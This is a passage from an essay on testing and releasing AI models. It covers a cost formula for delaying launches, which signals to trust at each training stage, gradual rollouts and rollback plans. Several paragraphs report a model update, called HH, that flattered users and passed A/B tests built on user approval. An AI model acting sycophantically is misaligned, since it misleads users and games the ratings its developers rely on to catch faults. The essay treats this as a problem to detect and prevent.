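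An investigation can still fail. The testers who worried about tone might have led the team to measure formality, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find one of the Claude Code bugs. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that the doubt reflects a real fault, q the chance that an investigation finds it, L the cost of launching with the fault, and D the cost of the delay. The investigation is worth it if

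p × q × L > D.

If p is 20% and q is 70%, a delay is worthwhile when a bad launch would do more than about seven times as much harm as the delay. A delay of a few days would easily have met that condition for an update to a product with 500 million weekly users.

Combining two of these rules seems best, though no experiment has compared them. A developer could set firm minimum scores on tests for serious harms, including sycophancy, choose among the versions that pass based on users' preferences, and investigate any unexplained conflict between scores and feedback before launch. It also needs to decide in advance what to do if the investigation finds nothing. One reasonable policy is to hold the model if the suspected fault could seriously hurt someone, and otherwise release it to a small share of users.

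### Which signal to trust at each stage

In data experiments, benchmarks deserve most of the weight. A team may compare dozens of data mixes, and the expected differences between them are usually too small for a few hundred votes to detect. The Tülu 3 experiments are good evidence that benchmarks can guide these choices and that a team needs unseen benchmarks to check for overfitting. How often someone should also chat with the resulting models is a matter of judgement, but the SmolLM3 bug suggests doing it after every major change to the data.

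The GPT-4o update shows that testing each change separately isn't enough. Ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, too many to train a model for each. A team can instead test the complete combination and, if it finds a fault, train ten more models that each leave out one change. The team should measure sycophancy throughout, because removing the reward based on users' ratings may not be enough to prevent it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), supervised fine-tuning generally increased sycophancy more than any other training stage.

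When choosing a checkpoint, developers can use benchmarks to make a shortlist and hands-on testing to decide between candidates with similar scores. The Olmo 3 team's experience with length limits supports this, since chatting revealed faults that the scores didn't. It is less clear how large a benchmark lead should be before it outweighs the results of hands-on testing. Staff would give better evidence if they compared candidates without knowing which was which and wrote down specific examples that other people could check.

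In a pre-release trial, developers should give outside testers' feedback the most weight on tone, clarity and whether the model fits the testers' work, but rely on experts and targeted tests to judge accuracy, safety and sycophancy. The GPT-4o A/B test and the experiments on sycophancy support this division. A sensible next step is to recruit some testers who use chat models for personal advice and ask for their feedback again after several weeks, though nobody has shown that this would have prevented the GPT-4o launch.

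During a live rollout, new complaints and samples of real conversations deserve more weight than the benchmarks, which the model has already passed. The public noticed HH's flattery within days, even though the A/B results had been positive. A developer can also look for a known fault without relying on users to report it, as OpenAI did when it measured sycophancy in GPT-5's live traffic. Thumbs ratings alone would not be enough, because HH could have passed every step of a gradual rollout judged by user approval.

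Gradual rollouts also limit the harm from faults that nobody anticipated. If a fault seriously harms one in 10,000 users, a release to 500 million people would harm 50,000 of them, while a first stage limited to 1% of those people would harm about 500. OpenAI took about a day to give HH to everyone. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations and then, within days, to paying users. Developers have to judge how long each stage should last, since a fault that develops over weeks of conversation won't appear in a few days.

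The developer should decide beforehand what would make it stop the rollout and which version it would restore. That version should pass the same tests as the new one. OpenAI could withdraw HH quickly because GG was available, but it had no sycophancy test in place to check whether GG was a safe replacement.
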